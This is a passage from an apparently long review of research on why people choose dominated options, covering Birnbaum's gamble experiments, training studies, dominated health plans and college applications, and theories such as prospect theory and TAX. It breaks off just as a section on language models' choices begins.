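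In *Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making* (1999), Diederich and Busemeyer found frequent violations when payoffs conflicted in this way and none when they rose and fell together. Birnbaum notes that the violation rate never exceeded 50%, so conflict had a weaker effect than his recipe. The choice is also harder to call a mistake because fear of regret could justify it, as in the Bonn experiment.

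### Teaching people to split the branches

If people choose G− because they don't see that the coalesced and split forms are equivalent, showing them the equivalence should help. In earlier studies by Birnbaum, more educated people violated dominance less often. The rate was about 70% among people who had finished only high school, 60% among those with a bachelor's degree, and 50% among those with a doctorate. It was 42% among people with doctorates who had read an article or book on decision making. This suggests that training might help, but people who take doctorates differ from others in many other ways.

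Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues directly tested whether training helps people spot the dominance. Their project grew out of a disagreement in 2010 over whether people could learn this easily. They agreed that the training would be impressive if it brought the violation rate in a similar choice well below 50%.

Their first experiment had 1,309 online recruits, of whom they kept 1,072 after removing duplicates and the fastest and slowest responses. Participants saw the gambles as lottery tickets with prizes in pounds, arranged in rows so that they could compare prizes vertically. For G+ and G−, 68% chose the dominated gamble in the coalesced form, compared with 18% of a separate group who saw the split form. In a second pair constructed the same way, 71% chose the dominated gamble before training.

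The people who had seen a coalesced pair then practised with an animation of the same pair. They had to switch it between its coalesced and split forms at least six times, while lines appeared and faded, marking where the branches divided. The instructions were to compare the gambles ticket by ticket and find the one that always paid at least as much. Everyone then chose between G+ and G− in the coalesced form.

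The overall violation rate fell by only 11 percentage points. Among people who had trained on G+ and G−, it fell from 68% to 55%. Among those who had trained on the other pair, 71% first violated dominance on that pair, and 63% then chose G− over G+. Across both groups, 166 people switched from the dominated gamble to the dominant one, while 92 switched the other way.

People also chose between the gambles during the training, when they could see both the split and coalesced forms. Even then, a third picked the dominated gamble. Of the 463 who picked the dominant gamble, 240 chose the dominated one in the coalesced test that followed. Evidently, many people compared the gambles correctly when they could see the split form but did not do so afterwards.

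Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why so many violations remained and whether the training had worked at all. They divided 1,998 people into five groups of about 400. All the rates below are for G+ and G− in the coalesced form.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No training, 20-second pause | 65% | 66% |
| Training | 70% | 59% |
| Training, with a question about which gamble was likelier to turn out better | 77% | 61% |
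| Training, with the same question and the option of saying "indifferent" | 74% | 53% |
| Training before making any choice | – | 56% |

Seeing the problem a second time did not by itself improve people's choices, since the group that only waited did not improve. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues had found that violations became less common without any instruction, but over an hour or more of repeated choices. Compared with the group that only waited, training lowered the violation rate by 11.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Repeated choices suggested that the training had changed people's preferences rather than just making their answers more or less erratic.

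Some people might have stuck with a bad answer to stay consistent. If so, the group that trained before making any choice should have done much better. Its violation rate was 56%, compared with 59% for people who had chosen beforehand, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Hardly anyone recognised G+ as the better bet but chose G− for some reason other than money. The experimenters asked one group which gamble they preferred and which was "more likely to yield a better outcome". The correct answer to the second question is G+, because if one ticket were drawn from each lottery, G+ would pay more 14% of the time and G− would pay more 9% of the time. Before training, 305 of the 395 people in this group preferred G−, and 294 of those 305 also said that G− was more likely to yield a better outcome.

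The second question may have measured beliefs about chances poorly. The experimenters included another pair in which one lottery paid slightly more on 16 of 20 tickets but had a much smaller top prize. Only about half the group said this lottery was more likely to give a better outcome, and fewer did after the training. Some people were probably naming whichever gamble looked better overall. So the people who chose G− may have misjudged the chances, or they may just have had a favourable impression of that gamble. Either way, they did not think they were choosing the worse one.

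Indifference explains very little of the preference for G−. Before training, only 17 of 401 people who could say they had no preference between G+ and G− did so, and 74% still chose G−. The share choosing G− fell more after training in this group than in the group that had training alone, but no untrained group answered the same questions, so the extra improvement may not come from the training.

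People who switched between the two forms more often during training were slightly less likely to choose G− afterwards. More practice may have helped them, or careful people may have both switched more and chosen better.

The same 401 people also chose between G+ and a copy of G+ with its 90% chance of £96 split into 85% and 5%. The two gambles are identical, so the natural answer is "indifferent", which 132 people gave before training. Of the other 269, 214 preferred the split copy and 55 preferred the original. After training, 72 of the 269 changed their answer to "indifferent".

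## Do people choose dominated options when the stakes are real?

The two gambles in Birnbaum's recipe differ by only 40 cents on average, so people lose little by choosing the worse one. They might take more care when choosing a year's health insurance or a university place. Researchers can test this because insurance menus and admissions systems sometimes contain options that are dominated according to their published terms, and choosing one can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

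### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

American employers often offer several health plans. Each has a premium, which the employee pays whether or not she needs care, and a deductible, the amount of her medical bills she must pay each year before the insurer contributes. A plan with a lower deductible usually has a higher premium, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much care she will need. But if the extra premium is larger than the most the lower deductible could save her, that plan will cost her more however much care she needs.

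Suppose two plans cover the same doctors and treatments and pay every bill above the deductible. One has a $1,600 premium and a $500 deductible. The other has a $1,000 premium and a $1,000 deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the $500 deductible | Total cost with the $1,000 deductible | Saving from the $1,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best case) | $1,600 | $1,000 | $600 |
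| $500 | $2,100 | $1,500 | $600 |
| $750 | $2,100 | $1,750 | $350 |
| $1,000 or more (worst case) | $2,100 | $2,000 | $100 |

The plan with the lower deductible costs more in every row, because the employee pays $600 extra in premiums to avoid at most $500 in bills. If the insurer paid only 80% of the bills above the deductible, the lower deductible would save her at most $400, because she would still pay a fifth of the bills between $500 and $1,000.

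Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied employees' choices of health plans at a large American firm. Employees built their own plan by choosing a deductible and three other cost-sharing terms, which made 48 possible plans. The plans were otherwise the same, and at the firm's prices, a plan with a high deductible dominated nearly every matching plan with a lower one. Of 23,894 employees, about three in five chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending equalled 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Employees on low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most people did not switch to a better plan the next year.

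Poor health and caution can't explain these choices, because the dominated plan costs more however ill the employee becomes. A shortage of cash might explain some of them. Premiums are spread across paychecks, while a single hospital visit can use up the whole deductible, so an employee who couldn't come up with $1,000 at once might knowingly pay more overall for a lower deductible.

Bhargava and his co-authors tested other explanations by giving people hypothetical menus of insurance plans. Many still chose dominated plans from a menu of only a few, so the size of the original menu was not the main problem. Dominated choices became much rarer when people saw what each plan would cost in total, which would not have happened if they had knowingly wanted a low deductible. The researchers concluded that most of the employees had not understood how the parts of an insurance plan work together.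 Because the choices in the experiments were hypothetical, they can't show how much the employees would have saved with a better display.

Other firms offer similar menus. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared high- and low-deductible plans at firms that offer both. They estimate that the high-deductible plan is financially better across a wide range of medical needs at roughly half of these firms, typically by more than $500 a year. The high-deductible plan has the lower maximum cost at 65% of firms. Employers may create such menus unintentionally. Low-deductible plans cost more per member if they attract employees who need more care. If an employer passes the whole difference on to staff, the extra premium can exceed the most that the lower deductible could save.

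*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) combines a survey of employees at a large public university with their benefit records from 2014 to 2017. Employees in dominated health plans were more likely to miss out on retirement contributions that the university would have paid if they had saved more. A confusing insurance menu can't fully explain these employees' losses, because retirement saving has no deductible to misread.

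### University applicants who turn down free tuition

Hungary assigns university places through a central system. Applicants can list a course twice, once with a tuition waiver and once without. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants passed up a free chance of a waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600. A year's work at the Hungarian minimum wage paid about $4,000 in 2013. Roughly one or two in a hundred applicants therefore lost money by passing up the chance of a waiver.

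To see why such a list can only hurt the applicant, it helps to know how the system works. It uses a version of a procedure called deferred acceptance:

1. The system considers each applicant for the first place on her list.
2. Each course provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest scores, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the others.
3. The system considers each rejected applicant for the next place on her list. If her score is high enough, she displaces someone the course was provisionally keeping.
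4. The process continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to try.

An applicant who ranks a funded place first and fails to get it has the same chance of the unfunded place as if she had ranked that first. She also pays nothing extra, because the application fee depends on the number of courses, and a course listed both with and without funding counts once.

*Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), an earlier version of the research, illustrates both mistakes with a single list. The applicant ranks unfunded biology first and funded biology third, so if she gets the unfunded place, the system never considers her for the funded one. She ranks unfunded applied economics second and leaves out the funded version of that course.

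Shorrer and Sóvágó think that applicants make these mistakes mostly when they expect them to cost nothing. Waivers depend on academic results, and weaker applicants, who are less likely to get one, made more mistakes. In 2012 the government sharply cut waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences, and mistakes in applications to those fields more than quadrupled. Other changes that year might have contributed, so Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared courses on the same person's list in applications from before the cut, and found more mistakes with the courses where waivers were harder to get. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* presents both results as evidence that these choices respond to economic incentives.

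Applicants with no chance of a waiver lose nothing by not asking for one, but many who didn't ask would have received it. They had either underestimated their chances or been too sure of them. Richer applicants made more of these mistakes than poorer ones with similar results, perhaps because the money mattered less to them. In the American firm, by contrast, low-income employees were more likely to choose badly.

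Calling the rankings mistakes assumes that applicants care only about the place they get. An applicant might prefer to leave the money to someone poorer, or might find it easier not to ask than to be refused. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found the same behaviour in Israel under conditions that weaken some of these explanations. The applicants were highly educated, and the organisers had told them in many ways that honest ranking was safe. The organisers had also said that nobody would publish the lists, that funding was a sign of ability and that it came with no obligations. A large fraction of applicants still ranked an unfunded place above a funded place on the same programme.

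### Options judged one at a time

Insurance menus and application forms let people see both options. When people judge each option by itself, they can value the worse one more highly, even if both are easy to understand.

Mellers, Weiss and Birnbaum (1992), in *Violations of Dominance in Pricing Judgments*, asked 58 students to imagine owning 112 gambles and to name the lowest price they would accept for each. Two of the gambles gave a 95% chance of $83.50. Otherwise, one paid nothing and the other paid $31.50. The second gamble dominates the first because it pays at least as much in every case. Yet 54% of the students put a higher price on the gamble that could pay nothing, and only 28% put a lower price on it.

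The experimenters then told 39 paid volunteers that they would play whichever of two gambles they priced higher, for a bonus. With this incentive, 36% gave the worse gamble the higher price, compared with 45% of unpaid students, a difference that could be due to chance. When the experimenters showed the volunteers their prices, only one defended pricing the worse gamble higher. Most of the others said they had made a mistake.

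The cause seems to be how people treat zero. At all seven probabilities tested, students on average asked *less* for a gamble with a top prize of $83.50 when its lower prize was $5.40 than when it was nothing. Only 20% of students put a higher price on the gamble when it could lose $5.40 than when it could pay nothing, which is evidence against the idea that $83.50 looks more attractive when the other outcome is worse.

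Mellers and colleagues suggest instead that people give zero too little weight. A person can work out the average payoff of a gamble that pays $83.50 or nothing by multiplying $83.50 by its probability, but with two prizes she has to balance one against the other. If, to use invented weights, the 5% branch counted for 10% of her judgement when it pays nothing and 30% when it pays $31.50, she would value the worse gamble at 0.9 × $83.50, or $75.15, and the better one at 0.7 × $83.50 + 0.3 × $31.50, or $67.90.

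People rarely make this error when they choose between the gambles directly. Birnbaum and Sutton offered 72 people a choice between two gambles that each had a 95% chance of paying $96. Otherwise, one paid $24 and the other paid nothing. Only five people chose the one that could pay nothing. Someone who sees the gambles together can ignore the shared chance of $96 and compare $24 with nothing, so the weight she would have given to zero no longer matters. People also make the error less often when they price fewer gambles, perhaps because they remember their earlier prices. Among 304 students who priced 20 gambles, 31% priced the worse gamble in this pair higher, and 45% priced the better one higher.

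In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found similar reversals with ordinary goods and no risk. Some students said how much they would pay for one product, and others priced both products side by side.

| Product | Price when judged alone | Price when judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 40 pieces of dinnerware, 9 of them broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
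| 24 pieces of dinnerware, none broken | $32.69 | $29.70 |

The larger dinnerware set contains everything in the smaller one plus seven more unbroken pieces. Hsee argues that few people know what 8 ounces of ice cream or 31 good plates and cups should cost, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full or a set is damaged. People judging one product rely on the feature they can easily evaluate, even if it matters less. When they see both products, they can compare them and notice that 8 ounces is more than 7. Hsee expected people in the ice cream business to be less easily misled, because they know what a given amount is worth.

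In another of Hsee's experiments, students read that a shop's scarves cost $5 to $50 and its coats $50 to $500. They thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat. The coat costs more but doesn't dominate the scarf, since a person may have more use for a scarf.

A later team repeated the gift, ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 people. According to *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk on the project, people who judged the options separately again favored the worse one in all three experiments. The effect was less than half its original size for ice cream, somewhat smaller for dinnerware and larger for the gifts. Support was weaker for Hsee's unsurprising finding that people value the better option more when they see both.

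Hsee acknowledges that people who judge separately don't strictly violate dominance. Each student in those groups saw only one product and could not have known that a better one existed. The people in the pricing experiment had seen both gambles, so their own answers contradict each other.

### Description, complexity, inattention or distrust?

*Violations of Dominance in Decision-Making* (Kourouxous and Bauer, 2019) reviews research from business, psychology and economics and groups violations by five leading causes: framing, reference points (judging an outcome against some standard), certainty effects (a special attraction to sure things), bounded rationality (limits on what people can attend to and work out) and emotional responses. Hsee's cup sizes fit the second group well. The health plans fit at least two groups, framing because people chose better when they saw total costs, and bounded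 rationality because they needed to see the totals only if they could not or did not work them out themselves.

The way health plans are described therefore accounts for a good part of the errors employees make in choosing them. A list of premiums and deductibles masks which plan is worse, because the worse plan looks better on one of the two figures. Seeing the options side by side helps an ice cream buyer who compares ounces, but not an employee who compares deductibles. Complexity also contributes, since the employee has to combine the figures, though offering fewer plans did not solve the problem. Inattention may explain why so many people kept a bad plan for a second year.

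The pricing and ice cream results depend on whether people see the options together. The gambles had the same wording in the pricing task and the direct choice, so the difference between those two error rates is not a description effect in the sense used for G+ and G−.

Wording is an unlikely cause of the admissions errors, because the two versions of a course differ only in whether the student pays. Carelessness doesn't fit well either, since careless applicants would make as many mistakes when waivers are easy to get as when they are hard to get. A better explanation is that applicants think they are unlikely to get a waiver, or don't understand that asking for one is safe. Distrust could also explain the errors. An applicant who suspects that a university will hold a request for funding against her has a reason to rank the unfunded place first, whatever the organisers say, and her ranking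 would look the same as that of someone who didn't understand the rules.

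## What theories explain these choices?

Three findings about G+ and G−, the pair of gambles from Birnbaum's recipe, are hard to explain together. Most people choose the worse gamble, G−, when each gamble has three branches, but few do when each has four branches and the prizes line up. Training people to see that the two forms are equivalent helps only a little. Most people who choose G− also think it is more likely to pay better.

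### Prospect theory

Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) is the best-known description of how people choose between gambles. It divides each choice into two stages. People first simplify the options, which the theory calls editing, and then evaluate what is left and take the option with the highest value.

Evaluation relies on two curves. The value function, v, turns gains and losses into subjective values. It flattens as the amounts grow, so the difference between winning $100 and $200 feels bigger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function, π, turns each probability into a decision weight. Small probabilities get more weight than they should, and moderate and large ones get less. A gamble that pays *x* with probability *p*, *y* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing has the value

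π(*p*)v(*x*) + π(*q*)v(*y*).

The weights people give to probabilities can lead them to choose a dominated gamble, but the value function alone can't, because a bigger prize always has a bigger value. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1986 that a small probability gets more total weight when it is split into parts. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) later estimated a curve that gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%, a 6% chance 14.4% and a 7% chance 15.6%. A 7% chance of $45 therefore looks less attractive than a 6% chance of $45 plus a 1% chance of $44, although the second gamble is dominated. If the parts had less total weight than the whole, people would make the opposite mistake and turn down a split gamble even when one of its parts paid slightly more. Only weights proportional to the probabilities rule out both mistakes.

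The editing stage is meant to prevent such mistakes. People first discard any option they can see is dominated. If they find none, they merge branches that pay the same amount and then evaluate the options. In the five-colour marble problem everyone saw the dominance, so the weights did not affect their choices. In the four-colour version many people missed it, and the weights then made the worse box seem better because its wins were split into 6% and 1% branches instead of a single 7% branch.

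This account also fits the choices between G+ and G−. If we extend the formula to three prizes by adding a third term, the 1992 curves give G− a value of 44.9 and G+ a value of 42.0. The account therefore predicts that people will choose G− unless they notice, in the split form, that G+ dominates it.

The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify which cases of dominance people notice. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues describe a way to test the theory. Suppose people can see that G+ dominates the root gamble (a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96) and that the root dominates G−, but can't see that G+ dominates G−. They would then choose in a circle, taking G+ over the root, the root over G− and G− over G+. An earlier experiment from the same collaboration tested for this pattern and found little evidence that more than a few people followed it.

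### Cumulative prospect theory

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman replaced the formula. The old one didn't always respect dominance, which many theorists were reluctant to give up, and it was awkward for gambles with many prizes. They adopted a solution that the economist John Quiggin had proposed in 1982, which is to apply the weighting curve to the chance of winning *at least* a given amount instead of to each branch separately. For gains, the weight of a prize is

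W(chance of that prize or more) − W(chance of more than that prize),

where W is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

To see why nobody who follows this formula can choose a dominated gamble, think of the prizes as rungs on a ladder. Both G+ and G− pay at least $12, and then there is some chance of reaching $14, $90 and $96. We can rearrange the formula so that each step up the ladder counts according to the chance of getting that far:

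v(12) + W(chance of at least $14) × [v(14) − v(12)] + W(chance of at least $90) × [v(90) − v(14)] + W(chance of at least $96) × [v(96) − v(90)].

For G+ the three chances are 95%, 90% and 90%, and for G− they are 90%, 90% and 85%. Because W rises, G+ gets more credit for the first and third steps and the same credit for the second. The same argument works whatever the exact shape of the curve, and for any pair in which one gamble first-order stochastically dominates the other.

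Splitting a branch makes no difference either. If G+ lists its 90% chance of $96 as 85% and 5%, the two pieces have weights of W(85%) and W(90%) − W(85%), which add up to W(90%). With commonly used estimates of the curves, G+ is worth about as much as a certain $72.30 and G− about as much as a certain $71.70, whether their branches are coalesced or split.

Tversky and Kahneman's new theory no longer needed an editing stage to remove dominated options, but they acknowledged that it could not explain why people chose these options when the dominance was hidden, as in their own marble problem. They kept a stage in which people form their own picture of the options. A defender of the theory could attribute the error to this stage, but Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how it works.

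Adding random error to the theory can't explain a violation rate of 70%. If everyone preferred G+, errors could push the rate towards 50% but not above it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked people the same questions twice to separate errors from preferences. They estimated that, without training, 72–74% of people preferred the dominated gamble in the two pairs tested, and that people made errors in only 13–14% of their choices.

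The theory guarantees dominance only within a single choice, so it doesn't protect people who bracket narrowly.

### Which principle do people break?

Cumulative prospect theory isn't the only theory that fails here. Birnbaum and Navarrete prove that people must prefer G+ if their preferences are transitive and they follow two other principles:

- **Outcome monotonicity.** Raising one prize and leaving everything else alone makes a gamble better.
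- **Coalescing equivalence.** Merging or splitting branches that pay the same amount makes a gamble neither better nor worse.

The proof retraces the recipe:

1. By coalescing equivalence, the root gamble is as good as a gamble with two 5% chances of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. Raising one $12 to $14 gives G+, so G+ is better than the root.
2. By coalescing equivalence again, the root is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $96 and an 85% chance of $96. Lowering the 5% prize to $90 gives G−, so G− is worse than the root.
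3. By transitivity, G+ is better than G−.

Anyone who prefers G− must therefore break at least one of the principles. People probably don't break outcome monotonicity, because that principle alone makes G+ better in the split form, where most people do choose G+. They probably don't break transitivity either, because so few people seem to make circular choices. That leaves coalescing equivalence, which most people also broke when Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues offered them G+ and its split copy.

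### The TAX model

Birnbaum's transfer-of-attention-exchange (TAX) model drops the assumption of coalescing equivalence. In this model, a gamble's value is a weighted average of its prizes, and people work out the weights in two steps.

First, each branch gets attention according to its probability, S(*p*) = *p*^0.7. Two 5% branches together get more attention than one 10% branch (0.246 compared with 0.200). Then attention moves from better prizes to worse ones, as if the better branches paid a tax. In a gamble with *n* branches, each branch gives 1/(*n* + 1) of its attention to every branch with a lower prize. If we number the branches from the best prize to the worst, branch *i* ends up with the weight

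w*ᵢ* = S(*pᵢ*) − (*n* − *i*) × S(*pᵢ*)/(*n* + 1) + [sum of S(*pⱼ*) over all better branches *j*]/(*n* + 1).

The value of a gamble is the sum of each weight times its prize, divided by the sum of the weights. With the standard settings for small sums of money, which count each dollar the same (u(*x*) = *x*), an even chance of winning $100 or $10 has a value of $40. This is $15 less than its average payoff, so the tax alone makes people cautious.

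G+ has three branches, so a quarter of each branch's attention moves to each lower branch. The top branch starts with 0.9^0.7 = 0.9289, and the other two start with 0.05^0.7 = 0.1228 each.

- The $96 branch gives away half and keeps 0.4645.
- The $14 branch gives a quarter of its own attention to the $12 branch and receives 0.2322 from the $96 branch, for a total of 0.3243.
- The $12 branch gives nothing away and receives 0.2322 and 0.0307, for a total of 0.3858.

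Multiplying each prize by its weight, adding the results, and dividing by the total weight of 1.1745 gives $45.80. The same calculation for G− gives $63.10. The difference comes from each branch's share of the total weight.

| | G+: $96 | G+: $14 | G+: $12 | G−: $96 | G−: $90 | G−: $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 5% | 5% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Weight in cumulative prospect theory | 73.4% | 7.9% | 18.6% | 67.6% | 5.9% | 26.6% |
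| Weight in TAX | 39.5% | 27.6% | 32.8% | 36.7% | 25.9% | 37.3% |

The middle branch pays $14 in G+ and $90 in G−. Its probability is only 5%, but in TAX it has over a quarter of the weight because so much attention shifts to it from the branch above.

In the split form, the two gambles have the same four probabilities and therefore the same four weights. Only the prizes differ, so G+ must have the higher value. The next table compares the predictions of TAX with those of both versions of prospect theory. The first row is in subjective values and the other two are in dollars.

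| | G+ coalesced | G− coalesced | G+ split | G− split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 formula, without editing | 42.0 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 45.5 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 72.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| TAX | 45.8 | 63.1 | 53.1 | 51.4 |

Birnbaum designed the recipe using a close relative of TAX, with parameter values from earlier experiments, and he and Navarrete then found the violations that model predicted, so he didn't choose the TAX formula to fit these results. When they fitted TAX and cumulative prospect theory to each student's choices, with the same number of adjustable parameters, TAX fit better for most students.

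As the table shows, the 1979 formula without editing also predicts the reversal. Birnbaum and colleagues tested the formula against TAX with different gambles. The safer gamble offered a 10% chance of $44 and a 10% chance of $40, and the riskier one offered a 10% chance of $98 and a 10% chance of $10. Both gambles paid the same amount the other 80% of the time, which was $2 in one question and $110 in another. In the 1979 formula, this shared payment adds the same value to both gambles, so the formula predicts that changing it won't change anyone's choice.

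Of the 295 people who saw the gambles as bar charts, 79 chose the safer gamble when the shared prize was $2 and the riskier one when it was $110, while 40 did the reverse. TAX predicts the more common switch, whereas cumulative prospect theory, with its usual curve, predicts the other. The remaining 176 people made the same choice both times, so this effect is much weaker than the effect of splitting.

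TAX can predict that people will choose a dominated gamble even when the dominance is easy to see. Birnbaum once wrote that it never does this, but withdrew the claim in an *Erratum*. For example, one gamble offers a 50% chance of $100, a 1% chance of $2 and a 49% chance of $1. Making $2 and $1 equally likely, at 25% each, plainly improves the gamble but lowers its value in TAX from $25.30 to $23.50. In TAX, the two equal branches get more attention than one large branch and one tiny one, which leaves less for the $100. Few people would probably prefer the first gamble, since students in Birnbaum and Navarrete's study chose the dominated option only 4% of the time in the study's easier choices.

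### Attention to contrasts and conflicts

In salience theory, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer propose that people pay most attention to large differences between the options, and so give extra weight to payoffs that contrast sharply. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) lists it among the recent theories that grew out of puzzles about risky choice.

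This idea doesn't explain the preference for G− if the contrasts are between prizes that the two gambles might pay. If each gamble is drawn separately, there is a 9% chance that G+ pays $96 and G− pays $12, a difference of $84. There is another 9% chance that G− pays between $76 and $84 more than G+. Splitting a branch doesn't change these chances. The contrasts that favour G+ are slightly larger, so extra attention to contrast should make G+ more attractive.

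People might instead compare the gambles line by line. In the coalesced form, the middle line sets $14 against $90, a striking difference in favour of G−, whereas no line in the split form favours G−. Line-by-line comparison explains the reversal as well as TAX does, but it applies only when people compare two gambles, whereas TAX gives each gamble its own value. Asking people to price each gamble alone would therefore help to separate the two explanations. In the marble problem, most people also put a higher cash value on the worse box, which favours TAX, but they had also been asked to choose between the boxes, so comparing them may have affected the values they gave.

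In theories of conflict, a person considers in turn the events that determine both options' payoffs. When one event favours the first option and another favours the second, the person feels torn and may choose the dominated one. This could explain the violations that Diederich and Busemeyer found when the same event raised one payoff and lowered the other. It can't explain the preference for G−, because splitting a branch doesn't change which tickets win which prizes, and matching the colours of the marbles made almost no difference.

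### Shortcuts and samples

People may compare features of the options instead of calculating a value for each. In the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006, a person checks a few features in order and chooses based on the first clear difference. Birnbaum and colleagues worked out its predictions for G+ and G−. The lowest prizes are equal, their probabilities differ by less than the 10 points needed to decide, and the highest prizes are equal. The chance of the highest prize is 90% in G+ and 85% in G−, so the person chooses G+. In the split form, all four features are the same, so the person has to guess. The heuristic therefore predicts few violations in the coalesced form and about 50% in the split form, which is nearly the opposite of what people do.

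Xia, Nobandegani and colleagues (2022), in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of Violation of Stochastic Dominance*, suggest that people imagine a few possible results and choose the gamble that does better across them. Each simulated person imagines between one and ten results. Results that would make a big difference come to mind too often, and the person partly corrects for this when averaging the results. Half of the simulated people first simplify the gambles by setting aside the lowest prize as a sure gain and removing its branch.

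Xia and colleagues compared their simulations with seven experiments by Birnbaum on 1,802 people. In the first five experiments, which used gambles with three branches, the correlations between simulated and real violation rates ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. In three choices between gambles with five branches, the simulated rates were 55–58%, while the real rates were 63–67%.

Imagining a few results doesn't seem to produce most of these violations. If we apply the formulas to someone who imagines a single result and doesn't simplify the gambles, she chooses G− about 49% of the time, no more than by guessing. The simplifying step must therefore account for much of the increase to 70%. It would also have to explain the reversal after splitting, because the chance of each result is the same in both forms. Xia and colleagues did not simulate any choices in the split form, and they left the comparison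 with TAX to future work.

### The cost of complexity

People may also avoid gambles that are complicated. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, require people to respect dominance only when two gambles have the same set of branch probabilities, since the comparison is then simple. They also assume that if both gambles pay the same prize on a branch with the same probability, replacing that prize with another won't change the choice. From these and some more technical assumptions, they prove that people value a gamble at

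expected utility − *c*,

where *c* depends only on the branch probabilities. If mixing a gamble with a worse one never produces something better than the original, *c* is a cost that never falls when a gamble gains another distinct prize or when its probabilities become more even.

A person who is averse to complexity might choose the root gamble over G+, because the root has two prizes instead of three. TAX predicts the same choice, with values of $58.10 for the root and $45.80 for G+. The predictions differ for the root and G−. Complexity aversion predicts a preference for the root, which is simpler and better, but TAX predicts a preference for G−, with a value of $63.10.

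Complexity costs can't explain why people prefer G− to G+. Both gambles have three prizes, and the probabilities in G− are more even, so its complexity cost is at least as high. Splitting a branch doesn't change the complexity cost, because Dong and Mononen merge branches with equal prizes before calculating it.

However, they describe an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger that fits their model better than it fits TAX. People stated the guaranteed amount they would accept in place of a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20. They gave essentially the same answers when the 60% chance appeared as two 30% chances of $20. Under TAX, this split should have lowered the gamble's value from $22.86 to $21.90. When the experimenters changed the two $20 prizes to $19.50 and $20.50, the average answer fell by 47 cents, so the answers depended on the number of different prizes rather than the number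 of branches.

This is hard to reconcile with Birnbaum's results, in which splitting changed most people's choices. But Bernheim and Sprenger's participants valued one gamble at a time, whereas Birnbaum's compared two. If splitting matters mainly because it changes which prizes people compare, both results make sense, and line-by-line attention explains them better than TAX does.

People may make other dominated choices because they dislike complexity. Dong and Mononen cite a study by Goodman and Puri in which investors bought simple bets on the options market even though cheaper alternatives dominated them. They also apply their model to insurance. Every loss above the deductible costs the insured person the same amount, so a lower deductible can leave her with fewer possible outcomes. She might pay extra for that simplicity, even if it means choosing a dominated health plan. However, the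 experiments with hypothetical insurance menus suggest that people choose dominated plans because they are confused.

### Why training fails and what people believe

A lesson in how to find the dominance improved choices by only about 11 percentage points. It should have helped much more if people chose G− only because they hadn't noticed the dominance, so the result is a problem for the editing stage in prospect theory. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that people still see a gamble as a set of separate branches, as in TAX, even after learning that branches can be split. But TAX doesn't include learning, so it doesn't predict how much training should help. The lesson was also short, and some people may not have understood it.

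Quick, intuitive judgements often persist even after people are told they are mistaken. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compare their result with research by Meyer and Frederick, who found this pattern in a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. In Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' first experiment, people who chose G+ took longer on average than people who chose G−, which could mean that they thought harder.

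Tversky and Kahneman gave the same people two versions of a choice between public health programmes, one describing them by the lives they would save and the other by the deaths that would occur. Many people wanted to avoid risk in the first version and take risks in the second, even though they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that framing effects are more like visual illusions than errors in calculation.

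The beliefs of people who choose G− count against any theory in which they knowingly accept a lower chance of doing better, including theories in which they do so to avoid regret or complexity. Beliefs and preferences also changed together. Of the 395 people who answered questions about both, 86 switched from G− to G+ on both questions after training, and 25 switched the other way.

Sampling explains this agreement easily, because a person can use the same imagined results to answer both questions. Line-by-line attention also explains it, if comparing $90 with $14 gives people a general impression that G− is better. TAX describes how people value gambles, not what they believe about the chances. But if people treated its weights as probabilities, they would expect G− to pay more 38% of the time and G+ 35% of the time in the coalesced form. In the split form, they would expect G+ to pay more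 47% of the time and G− 25%. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked about likelihood only in the coalesced form, so it remains to be tested whether beliefs reverse along with choices.

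## Do language models choose dominated options in gambles and games?

A language model can multiply prizes by probabilities almost instantly. In the marble problem, Birnbaum's recipe and the paired decisions, the dominated choice also pays less on average, so a model that always chose the highest average payoff would avoid all three mistakes without checking for dominance. But models don't always choose this way, and their answers depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

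### Gambles with plain dominance

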